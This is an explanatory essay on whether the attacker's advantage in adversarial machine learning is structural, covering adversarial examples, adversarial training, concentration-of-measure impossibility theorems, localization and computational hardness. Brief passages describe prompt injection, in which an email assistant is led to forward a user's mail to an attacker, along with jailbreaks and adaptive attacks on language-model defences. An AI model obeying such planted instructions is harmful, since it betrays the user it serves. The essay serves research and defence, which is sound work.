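# Is the Attacker's Advantage in Adversarial Machine Learning Structural or an Artefact of Current Methods?

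## The two sides of the dispute and the terms it uses

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine-learning models fail and how to stop them. Its central subject is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered or written to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For more than a decade, researchers have found such inputs far more easily than they have built models that resist them, and they disagree about why. One side holds that the attacker's advantage is structural, meaning that it follows from mathematics, limits on computation or the order in which attacker and defender move, and that no improvement in models, training or defences could remove it. The other side holds that the advantage is an artefact of current methods and that a better method would remove it.

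Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network for classifying images, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern computed from the network itself. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007 on the network's scale, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

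With language models, the attacker writes words instead of changing pixels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attack on a model built into an email program. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, which is called prompt injection, and the model forwards the user's mail to an inbox the attacker controls.

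Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 studies of how spammers could get past simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and also reported that, surprisingly, examples computed against one network often fooled another that had a different number of layers or was trained on different images. Prompt injection first appeared in the literature in 2022.

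### How researchers measure an attack

Any claim that a model is robust depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. In a white-box setting the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while in a black-box setting the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers assume a white-box attacker to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

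For images, what the attacker may change has a number attached: the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It is the largest change allowed, and researchers usually measure it with one of a family of distances called ℓp norms. If the attacker changes the *n* numbers that make up an image by amounts δ₁ to δₙ, the size of the whole change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(|\delta_1|^p + \dots + |\delta_n|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

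With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows towards infinity, only the largest single change matters, which gives the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice, lets every colour value in the picture change by up to 8 steps on its 0 to 255 scale. The set of all inputs within ε of the original is called a ball, and it roughly approximates the changes a person would not notice. Holding up inside the ball is necessary for real robustness but not sufficient, since a road-sign classifier that does so may still fail when someone puts stickers on the sign.

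Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the attacks that the testers tried. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) reported that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best ordinary models exceeded 95% clean accuracy, while the strongest known defence stayed below 50% robust accuracy against changes of the order of a hundredth of the colour range. Robust accuracy can overstate but not understate the classifier's true robustness, because a stronger attack that nobody has tried may cause more errors. The corresponding measure for the attacker is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal.

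Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider turns the model against its user's purpose. Neither has a natural ε, for reasons Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *Position*. An image attacker has to stay close to the original, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A developer who forbids bomb-making instructions forbids them in reply to any prompt, so the attacker may write anything, and distance from a starting prompt means nothing. Success is also harder to score, which makes attack success rates for jailbreaks less reliable than error rates on images. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such set-ups count any reply other than a refusal as a success,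 even a harmless one.

### Adversarial training as a game

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which shows the model adversarial examples with their correct labels during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits with a fast, single-step attack, and the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did misclassify an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

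Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into a general form that most later work has used:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underset{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\; \Big[\,\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label. Both come from 𝒟, the distribution of data the model will be used on, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. Theta (θ) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker adds a perturbation δ (delta) chosen from 𝒮, the set of allowed changes, which is typically the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

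The inner maximisation in the formula is the attack, in which the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes a fixed model's loss as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, in which the defender looks for parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. If the defender could reduce that average to almost zero, no attack within 𝒮 would work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

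Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small steps in the direction that raises the loss. To check whether this missed much worse points, they restarted the search from 100,000 random positions around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They admitted that isolated worse points might exist, but thought that methods using the same kind of information would struggle to find them. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack, and they concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

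### Where the attacker's advantage comes from

Earlier in 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot had set out the case for doubt in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* They observed that designing a trick to fool a model was so far much easier than designing a model that no trick could fool. They compared existing defences to a game of whack-a-mole, in which closing one hole leaves others open. For instance, models trained against one-step attacks were usually fooled by slower attacks that take many steps.

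One of their examples is a defence that hides information. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how a tiny change to the input would shift the output. If the defender makes the model report only its top label, tiny changes have no visible effect, and the attacker can no longer follow the gradient. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker can train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples against it, and use them on the original. The essay said that no one yet knew whether defence was "theoretically hopeless" or whether an optimal strategy would favour the defender.

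The arguments in this literature draw on three different asymmetries, which are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies.

**Coverage.** An attacker needs one failure, while a defender must be right everywhere. The usual definition of robust error, which Bubeck and colleagues also use, has this built in:

$$\Pr_{X\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\text{there is some } z \text{ with } \|z\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and } h(X+z)\neq f(X+z)\right]$$

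where *h* is the model's answer and *f* the true one. A single bad *z* is enough to count the whole input as lost. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 possible values for each, so the ball around one small photograph can hold 17³⁰⁷² images, a figure with almost 3,800 digits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) ends with the suggestion that correctness on an entire ball may be "asking for too much". Yet coverage cannot be the whole explanation. A cipher also has to withstand every possible attack, and as Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out, in cryptography the defender seems to have the upper hand. The burden becomes manageable when one argument deals with all the cases together, which is what a certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the model's output, does for a single input.

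**Order of play.** In the min-max formula, the defender fixes θ and the attacker then picks δ knowing θ. In any such game, the defender's loss is at least as large when the attacker moves second as when the attacker has to commit first. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned general attack methods against 12 published defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system, so the test is fair. However, the order may not be fixed in practice. A company that runs its model behind an interface can patch it after an attack, often without announcing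 the change, and the attacker then has to respond.

**Resources.** The one-step attack on GoogLeNet needs a single gradient computation, whereas adversarial training has to generate fresh attacks throughout the training run. That difference depends on the methods used, though, and can reverse. One well-known automated attack on language models makes 256,000 queries to find a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments), and skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) goes further, constructing a learning task in which limits on the attacker's computation give meaningful protection. The existence of adversarial examples therefore does not settle who has the advantage. Nasr and colleagues sensibly caution that a defence is not hard to break in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors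 can break it in 24 hours. When attacks are neither trivial nor computationally infeasible, the useful measure is the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources attackers need to keep their success rate when defenders use more.

### What "structural" could mean

Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations for the vulnerability of every known classifier, and a follow-up paper added a fifth. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) presents the five as possible "worlds". Four are versions of the structural claim, and the other is that the right algorithm exists but nobody has found it. The list leaves out the order of play, which needs its own row.

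| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No robust model exists | A proof whose assumptions fit real data | Any robust classifier, human beings included |
| A robust model exists but costs too much to run | A proof that every fast model fails on a realistic task | A robust system that runs at ordinary cost |
| A robust model exists but needs too much data | Data requirements that outrun any obtainable collection | A proof or experiment in which modest data suffices |
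| A robust model exists but no efficient method can learn it | A proof of intractability for a realistic task | A training method that succeeds |
| Order of play alone decides | Defences of every design fail once attackers can study them | A defence that holds after full disclosure |
| Artefact of current methods | A change in training or design that closes most of the gap and survives adaptive attacks | A proof of one of the structural claims for real tasks |

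These claims differ a good deal in strength. A need for more data may make robust learning harder without making it impossible. Bubeck and colleagues cite a task, built by Schmidt and colleagues, in which ordinary learning needs only one example but robust learning needs a number that grows with the square root of the input's dimension. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is on the order of 55 examples, a manageable number. Bubeck and colleagues also proved that, for a broad set of tasks, a robust classifier can be found from relatively few examples if one exists, though the computation may take impossibly long. Computing time may therefore be a greater obstacle than data, and they constructed a task on which a wide class of learning algorithms would need impossibly long to find a robust classifier.

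Those who dispute the claim that no robust model exists usually point to human vision. People make mistakes, but invisible noise does not make them mistake pandas for gibbons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large" because an adversary can often reduce a model's accuracy to random guessing, even where the model beats people on clean inputs. It also notes that people seem vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have only a brief time to look. The comparison with humans is good evidence that robustness to small perturbations of photographs is possible, but it is weaker evidence for robustness in language, since people often fall for well-written fraud.

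On the artefact side, Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, argues that practical problems most likely have robust classifiers that take little computation to run and to learn. In a simple task Khoury analysed, changing only the training algorithm changed how robust the solution was. Plain gradient descent found a solution whose robustness held steady as the number of training examples and input features grew, while popular faster methods such as Adam found one whose robustness shrank towards zero. Degwekar and colleagues also lean this way. They proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a basic ingredient of cryptography, and they would be very surprised if sorting photographs did that.

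Both arguments are about plausibility. An invented task on which robust learning is hard shows that such tasks can exist, but not that image recognition is one of them. The belief that the right algorithm exists but hasn't been found is hard to refute, because every failed defence is compatible with it. Repeated failures do count against it, however, and Rando and colleagues judge that even the "toy" problem of small ℓp changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They also report the opposing view that newer language models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They think this may well be true of the average attack, but that resistance to the worst attack has barely improved.

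## Theorems on whether a robust classifier can exist

The strongest structural claim is that some tasks have no robust classifier, however much data or computing power is available. Several groups proved versions of this claim in 2018. Their proofs rely on the same fact about high-dimensional geometry, and whether the results apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed among all possible images.

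### Concentration of measure

Concentration of measure is the tendency for nearly all of a high-dimensional space to lie close to any region of substantial size. A sphere of radius 1 is a simple example. In 10 dimensions, about 61.5% of its surface is either in a given hemisphere or within distance 0.1 of it, measured along the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the share is about 99.92%.

The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with *n* coordinates the typical size of each is about 1/√*n*. A point's height above the edge of the red half is one of those coordinates. In 10 dimensions a typical height is about 0.32, so a step of 0.1 seldom reaches the edge. In 1,000 dimensions a typical height is about 0.03, so the same step carries almost every unpainted point across.

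Painting a different half of the sphere does not help. The isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all regions of a given size, a round cap gains the least area when it grows outwards by a fixed distance. A half made of stripes or scattered patches would therefore be within that distance of even more of the sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the result concerns measure and not any particular classifier architecture. This generality makes it attractive for an impossibility proof.

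### The bound for images in a cube

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used this geometry to prove a theorem about classifiers. They describe each class by a probability density, so a random picture of a cat is a draw from the cat density. A classifier is any rule that divides the space into regions, one per label. A picture from class *c* has an adversarial example if the classifier assigns some point within ε of it a label other than *c*.

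On the sphere, the proof starts with a class whose region fills at most half the surface. The other labels then fill at least half, so nearly every point lies within ε of one of them. The exceptions, which are the only points that the classifier can get right and the attacker cannot move, cover at most this fraction of the sphere:

$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 dimensions, the safe region is at most about 0.4% of the sphere. For 10 dimensions the bound is 60%, which is useless because the other labels cover half the sphere, so the safe region can't exceed 50% even without any perturbation. Finally, the share of the class that can lie in the safe region is at most the region's size multiplied by the class's maximum density.

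Digital images do not lie on a sphere. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, they fill a cube with one dimension per value. Shafahi and colleagues used a different inequality there, and for ℓ2 changes they found that a random picture from class *c* is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

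(The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π.) Here *U*<sub>c</sub> is the peak density of the class, on a scale where images spread evenly over the whole cube have density 1. If the class is spread evenly in this way and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of it is misclassified or vulnerable. A change of length 1 alters each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by less than 5 steps out of 255 on average, and each value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by less than one step.

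The bound now depends on the peak density, *U*<sub>c</sub>. At ε = 1 it falls to zero once *U*<sub>c</sub> reaches about 145, and in 3,072 dimensions a class needs to be only slightly concentrated to reach that density. A class spread evenly over pixel values from 0 to 0.998, instead of 0 to 1, already has a density of about 470, so the bound gives no information about whether it is safe.

Real images are far more tightly packed than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that changes of size ε defeat every classifier on the original digits if and only if changes of size *b*ε defeat every classifier on digits enlarged *b* times, so enlargement leaves the fundamental limit unchanged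 relative to image size. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the digits grew, so for these images the added weakness came from training and not from dimension.

They then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions and also ten classes. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They argue that photographs vary more within a class and so have a lower peak density, which lowers the limit on robustness. This is plausible, but the experiment compares particular networks, so it can't show whether the limit is lower or the photographs are harder to learn.

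The theorem has two further limits. For the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used in most CIFAR-10 research, the formula gives a value below zero even for a class spread uniformly, and Shafahi and colleagues found sets showing that this weakness is not only due to a loose proof. The definition of an adversarial example also includes changes that carry a picture across the true border between two classes. If the classes fill the cube evenly, almost every point lies close to that border, so even a perfect classifier "fails", although its new answer is correct.

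Shafahi and colleagues discuss several possible ways around their theorem. A dataset confined to a low-dimensional surface has an infinite peak density, though an attacker could first add a little noise to move off the surface. A classifier could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, but attackers could then push good images into that region. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because every task has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can calculate the limit from the theorem. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that for complex images the limit is stricter than intuition suggests.

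### Images from a smooth generator

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the assumption about density with one about how images are generated. They assumed that a generative model *g* produces each image from a list of *d* random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. Many image generators work this way. They also assumed that *g* is smooth, so that small changes to the list make small changes to the image. The simplest measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest factor by which *g* can magnify the distance between two inputs.

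The proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to the lists of numbers and not to the pixels. Any division of the lists into classes leaves most of them close to a border, and a short step across that border becomes a step at most *L* times as long in the picture. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier

$$\Pr\left[\,r(x)\le \eta\,\right]\;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2},$$

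where *r*(*x*) is the smallest change that turns picture *x* into another picture that the generator could produce and the classifier labels differently. At η = 2*L* the probability is at least 83%. To see whether 2*L* is small, Fawzi and colleagues scaled the pictures so that their average length matches that of the lists, which is about √*d*. With *L* = 1, a change of length 2 is then a fifth of a typical picture for *d* = 100, but only a fiftieth for *d* = 10,000. The number of pixels plays no part.

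Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers will share many of their adversarial examples, which offers one explanation for the transfer between networks that Szegedy's group noticed in 2013. They showed that restricting the attacker to pictures the generator could make makes little difference, because a classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest such picture keeps at least half its robustness when the attacker may make any change.

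To put numbers on the bound, they trained a generator with *d* = 100 on CIFAR-10. They calculated that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images must be vulnerable to changes of 10% of a typical image's length. An adversarially trained network reached the same failure rate with changes of only 0.2%, and undefended networks with changes of about 0.02%. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36%, but the best network they tested reached that failure rate at 1.4%. The bound holds for images from these generators, and the networks were far less robust than it allows.

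The theorem also implies that if human vision withstands small changes, as most work in the field assumes, then no smooth generator with a very large *d* can describe natural images correctly. Fawzi and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest that good models of images must either be low-dimensional or jump abruptly between classes.

### Measuring concentration on real datasets

The obvious reply to these theorems is to check the assumption. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way of doing so from sample images alone. They begin with a classifier that makes some mistakes on unaltered inputs, and call the set of inputs it gets wrong its error region. An attacker succeeds on any image within ε of that region. No classifier with an error rate of at least α can therefore have an error rate under attack below

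$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon)\;:\;\mu(E)\ge\alpha\},$$

where μ is the probability that the data assign to a region, *E* is a candidate error region, and *E*<sub>ε</sub> is everything within ε of it. If the data are concentrated, *h* is close to 1 and robustness is hopeless. If some region of probability α grows only slightly when ε is added, concentration is not the obstacle.

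The researchers restricted the search to simple shapes because nobody can check every possible region. For ℓ∞ changes they considered everything outside a set of boxes, and for ℓ2 changes they considered sets of balls. They proved that the best answer within these shapes converges to the true one as the number of shapes and the number of samples rise together. For the boxes, their search program ranks the training images by how near their neighbours lie, sorts the most densely packed ones into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It takes everything outside the boxes as the error region, on the reasoning that a good error region should lie far from densely packed images. They then measured, on separate test images, how far the region spreads under attack.

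| Images and allowed change | Error region found: before attack | Error region found: under attack | Trained network: before attack | Trained network: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The CIFAR-10 network in the table is the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues. Its error rate under attack was almost 24 percentage points higher than concentration requires. On MNIST with ℓ∞ changes, the gap was small, which suggests that the MNIST network was already near the limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems are no reason to stop trying to build better ones.

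Their search could miss good regions, so the true limit on robust accuracy might be even higher than they estimated. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used a simpler shape, the half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut through the space. Half-spaces are provably the best regions for some bell-shaped distributions, and the distance from any image to the cut has an exact formula. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a classifier that errs on about 5% of unaltered images, Mahloujifar and colleagues had estimated that robust accuracy could reach about 82%. Using half-spaces raised that estimate to above 93%.

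These results are strong evidence against concentration as the main cause, at least for small images; neither group tested any larger than 32 by 32 pixels. However, finding a region that grows slowly shows only that a classifier could confine its mistakes there. Both groups say that learning such a classifier may be much harder or even infeasible.

### Localized data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer is a property now called localization. A localized distribution has its probability packed into very small regions of the input space. More exactly, a class is localized if there is a set *S* that contains all but a fraction δ of its probability and whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*:

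$$q(S)\ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

They proved that localization is necessary. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under ℓ2 changes of size ε, then at least one class must be localized in this sense, and if the classes are equally common, all of them must be (with a somewhat larger δ). The attacker can push any picture within ε of a region's surface out of the region, so only pictures in the core beneath that layer are safe. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. Removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 10<sup>−141</sup> of the volume, and no other shape inside that ball keeps a larger share. A robustly classified class has to fit into such a core.

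Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might be concentrated in the same small set, where no classifier could tell them apart. Pal and colleagues therefore defined a stronger condition. Each class *k* must have its own small set *S*<sub>k</sub>, and at most a fraction γ of its probability may fall within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They proved that under this condition there is a robust classifier with an error rate of at most δ + γ. It assigns label *k* to every point within ε of *S*<sub>k</sub>, except where these enlarged sets overlap. It may misclassify points in the overlaps, which adds at most γ to the error rate.

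One of their examples shows why the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not rule out a robust classifier for such data. On a sphere, class 1 occupies a small cap, reaching no further than 0.1 from a point *P*, and its density rises without limit towards *P*. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the peak density of class 1 is infinite, the impossibility bound for that class becomes one minus infinity, which rules out nothing. A flat cut that separates the cap from the rest is a robust classifier. Concentration of measure helps the defender here, because in 1,000 dimensions it places almost all of class 2 more than 1.4 from *P*. A border at distance 0.7 from *P* therefore leaves a margin of about 0.6 on either side.

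Both theorems are correct. The impossibility result holds for classes that are spread out, and the possibility result for classes that are packed into a small volume and separated from each other. Localization and concentration of measure can occur together. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) illustrates this with data spread evenly over a smaller cube inside the cube of all images. Shrinking the smaller cube makes the data more localized, but it does not change how concentrated they are when distance is the number of pixels changed. A class can therefore occupy a small enough volume to escape the impossibility bound while its images still lie close to any large subset of the class, so robustness also requires separation between classes.

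It is unknown whether natural images satisfy the stronger condition. Pal and colleagues (2023) infer that natural images are localized from the fact that people classify them robustly, so human vision is their evidence for localization rather than something localization explains. Their theorem also gives no general method for finding the small sets. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues make the same criticism in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), and derive checkable conditions for the case where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Classes do not form such clouds in pixel space, so they look for the clouds in the internal representation that a pretrained network computes from an image. They prove that an approximate fit is enough, with guarantees that weaken gradually as the fit gets worse. However, any result for images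 then depends on how strongly that network magnifies small changes.

### What happens as images get larger

Almost all of this evidence came from tiny images until June 2026, when Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues varied the resolution while keeping the content fixed, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used three datasets: VegSeed (4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes) and ResynthDB (17,411 synthetic images, to be classified by the generator that made them). They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side. For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways, making 192 networks in all: without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step.

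They first estimated localization at sizes from 32 to 96 pixels. For each class, they fitted the tightest box around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary, and computed a rate λ such that the box's volume is *e*<sup>−λn</sup>. A higher λ means tighter packing. The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, and λ also rose with size in the other collections. A 96-pixel picture has 27,648 values, so the box for the average seed class fills a fraction of the cube that, written as a decimal, has almost 35,000 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit.

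Given those figures, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to practical attacks. At λ = 2.91, it would guarantee adversarial examples only once changes averaged about 96% of the whole colour range. The estimate is rough because, to fit the boxes, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to turn each original picture into dozens of flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies, which may not represent the true class. The whole VegSeed collection also fits into a tiny box, with λ = 2.31 at 96 pixels. Much of the localization therefore arises because photographs do not look like random noise, and has little to do with separation between classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call generally intractable to assess.

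They then attacked all the networks and recorded how large a change it took to fool each one on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at each size. The change is the mean squared change per value, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Change needed at 64 pixels | Change needed at 400 pixels | Fall in change per value | Growth in total ℓ2 change |
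|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23-fold | 1.3-fold |

Larger pictures could be fooled with smaller, less visible changes to each value. For VegSeed, the average change fell from about 6.6 steps out of 255 to about 1.7. The total length of the change still grew, as the last column shows, because a 400-pixel picture has 39 times as many values. It would have grown 6.25-fold if the change per value had stayed constant. Forcing a particular wrong label took a mean squared change about two to four times as large, on average, as causing any wrong label.

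Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause this decline. Shafahi and colleagues' proof for enlarged digits suggests that the networks cause much of it. A defender with 256-pixel pictures can average each block of four by four pixels and pass the result to a 64-pixel network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change per value, so the attacker needs at least as large a change per value as against the 64-pixel network alone. For VegSeed, that is about nine times the change that fooled the best network trained at 256 pixels. The defender would lose some clean accuracy, since the low-resolution networks were typically less accurate. But because shrinking the picture removes the weakness, it is not a limit on every classifier. The weakness may have more to do with how large a set of inputs a network assigns to each class.

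### What the theorems rule out for real images

If two pictures from different classes lie a distance 2ε apart, an attacker with a budget of ε can move either one to the point halfway between them. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two pictures. Perfect robustness at large budgets is therefore impossible for any task with more than one class. The theorems also rule out robust classifiers for classes spread almost evenly over the space of images, and for images from very smooth generators with very many random inputs, though photographs probably belong to neither group.

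The theorems do not rule out a robust classifier for photographs at the perturbation budgets researchers use. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the measurements by Prescott and colleagues imply that concentration need not push the error rate under attack above about 7% when the error rate on unaltered images is 5%. An impossibility proof for that task would need another basis, such as classes that lie closer together than people believe. Nobody has proved that a robust classifier exists for photographs either, because nobody has shown that photographs are strongly localized. For high-resolution images, nobody has measured concentration directly. The theorems do not apply to jailbreaks, which have no natural ε.

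A robust classifier would not help a defender who could not find it. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adversarial examples might be too hard for an attacker to find even where they exist, and the same may be true of a robust classifier for the defender.

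## Theorems on the cost of computing a defence

Even if a robust classifier exists, a defender may never find it because the search may take too long. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem, *n*. They call an algorithm efficient if this number grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million. One that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps per second 40,000 years. A problem is computationally hard if no efficient algorithm solves it.

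The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One example is satisfiability, the question of whether some setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Checking a given setting is quick, but 100 variables have 2<sup>100</sup> settings. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

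In a typical problem from the class Σ₂ᴾ (read "sigma-two-P"), one player sets some of a formula's variables and an opponent then sets the rest. The task is to decide whether the player has a choice that makes the formula true whatever the opponent does. Checking a proposed choice is also hard, because it means ruling out every reply. Researchers conjecture that even a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step could not solve the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ efficiently.

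Hardness theorems can have little bearing on real systems, for three reasons. First, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so most instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy. Cryptographic assumptions are stronger and concern typical instances, since a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are safe. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) discusses what this difference means for learning. Second, researchers may have constructed the task or model in a proof just to prove the theorem. Third, a proof that an attack exists may not provide a way to find it.

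### Tasks on which robust learning is hard

In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task with two classes of inputs, where each input is a list of *d* numbers. In almost every direction, the two classes follow the same bell curve. In a few secret directions they lie far apart, but even there each class has the same average, spread and many further statistics as the bell curve. Anyone who knew the secret directions could tell the classes apart even after large perturbations. One extra coordinate reveals the label, so ordinary learning is easy. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a small change, so robust learning requires finding the secret directions.

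Bubeck and colleagues proved that this task is hard for statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data. Most known learning methods are of this type, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks. The number of averages such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with *d*, even if the error in each average shrinks exponentially with *d*. The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as giving an input the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those methods too. The only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms involve solving linear equations over finite fields, and this task is not of that kind.

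The obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of examples. A learner with unlimited time could check every candidate classifier against the training data, and the number of examples it would need grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2<sup>d</sup> candidates, it would need on the order of *d* examples but 2<sup>d</sup> checks.

Two results strengthen this point. Both describe a family of classifiers by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proved that if some member of the family is perfectly robust, a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough for robust learning. This matches the rate for learning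 without an attacker, whereas the best earlier bound for robust learning grew exponentially with *d*. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved a matching result for families with no perfectly robust member.

Both methods robustly train many classifiers on random parts of the data and combine them by majority vote. A single classifier trained this way can withstand every attack on its training examples and still have a weak spot near a new input. The vote fails only where at least half of the classifiers share a weak spot. Voting is essential because, for some families of classifiers with a VC dimension of 1, no learner that must output a single member of the family can succeed.

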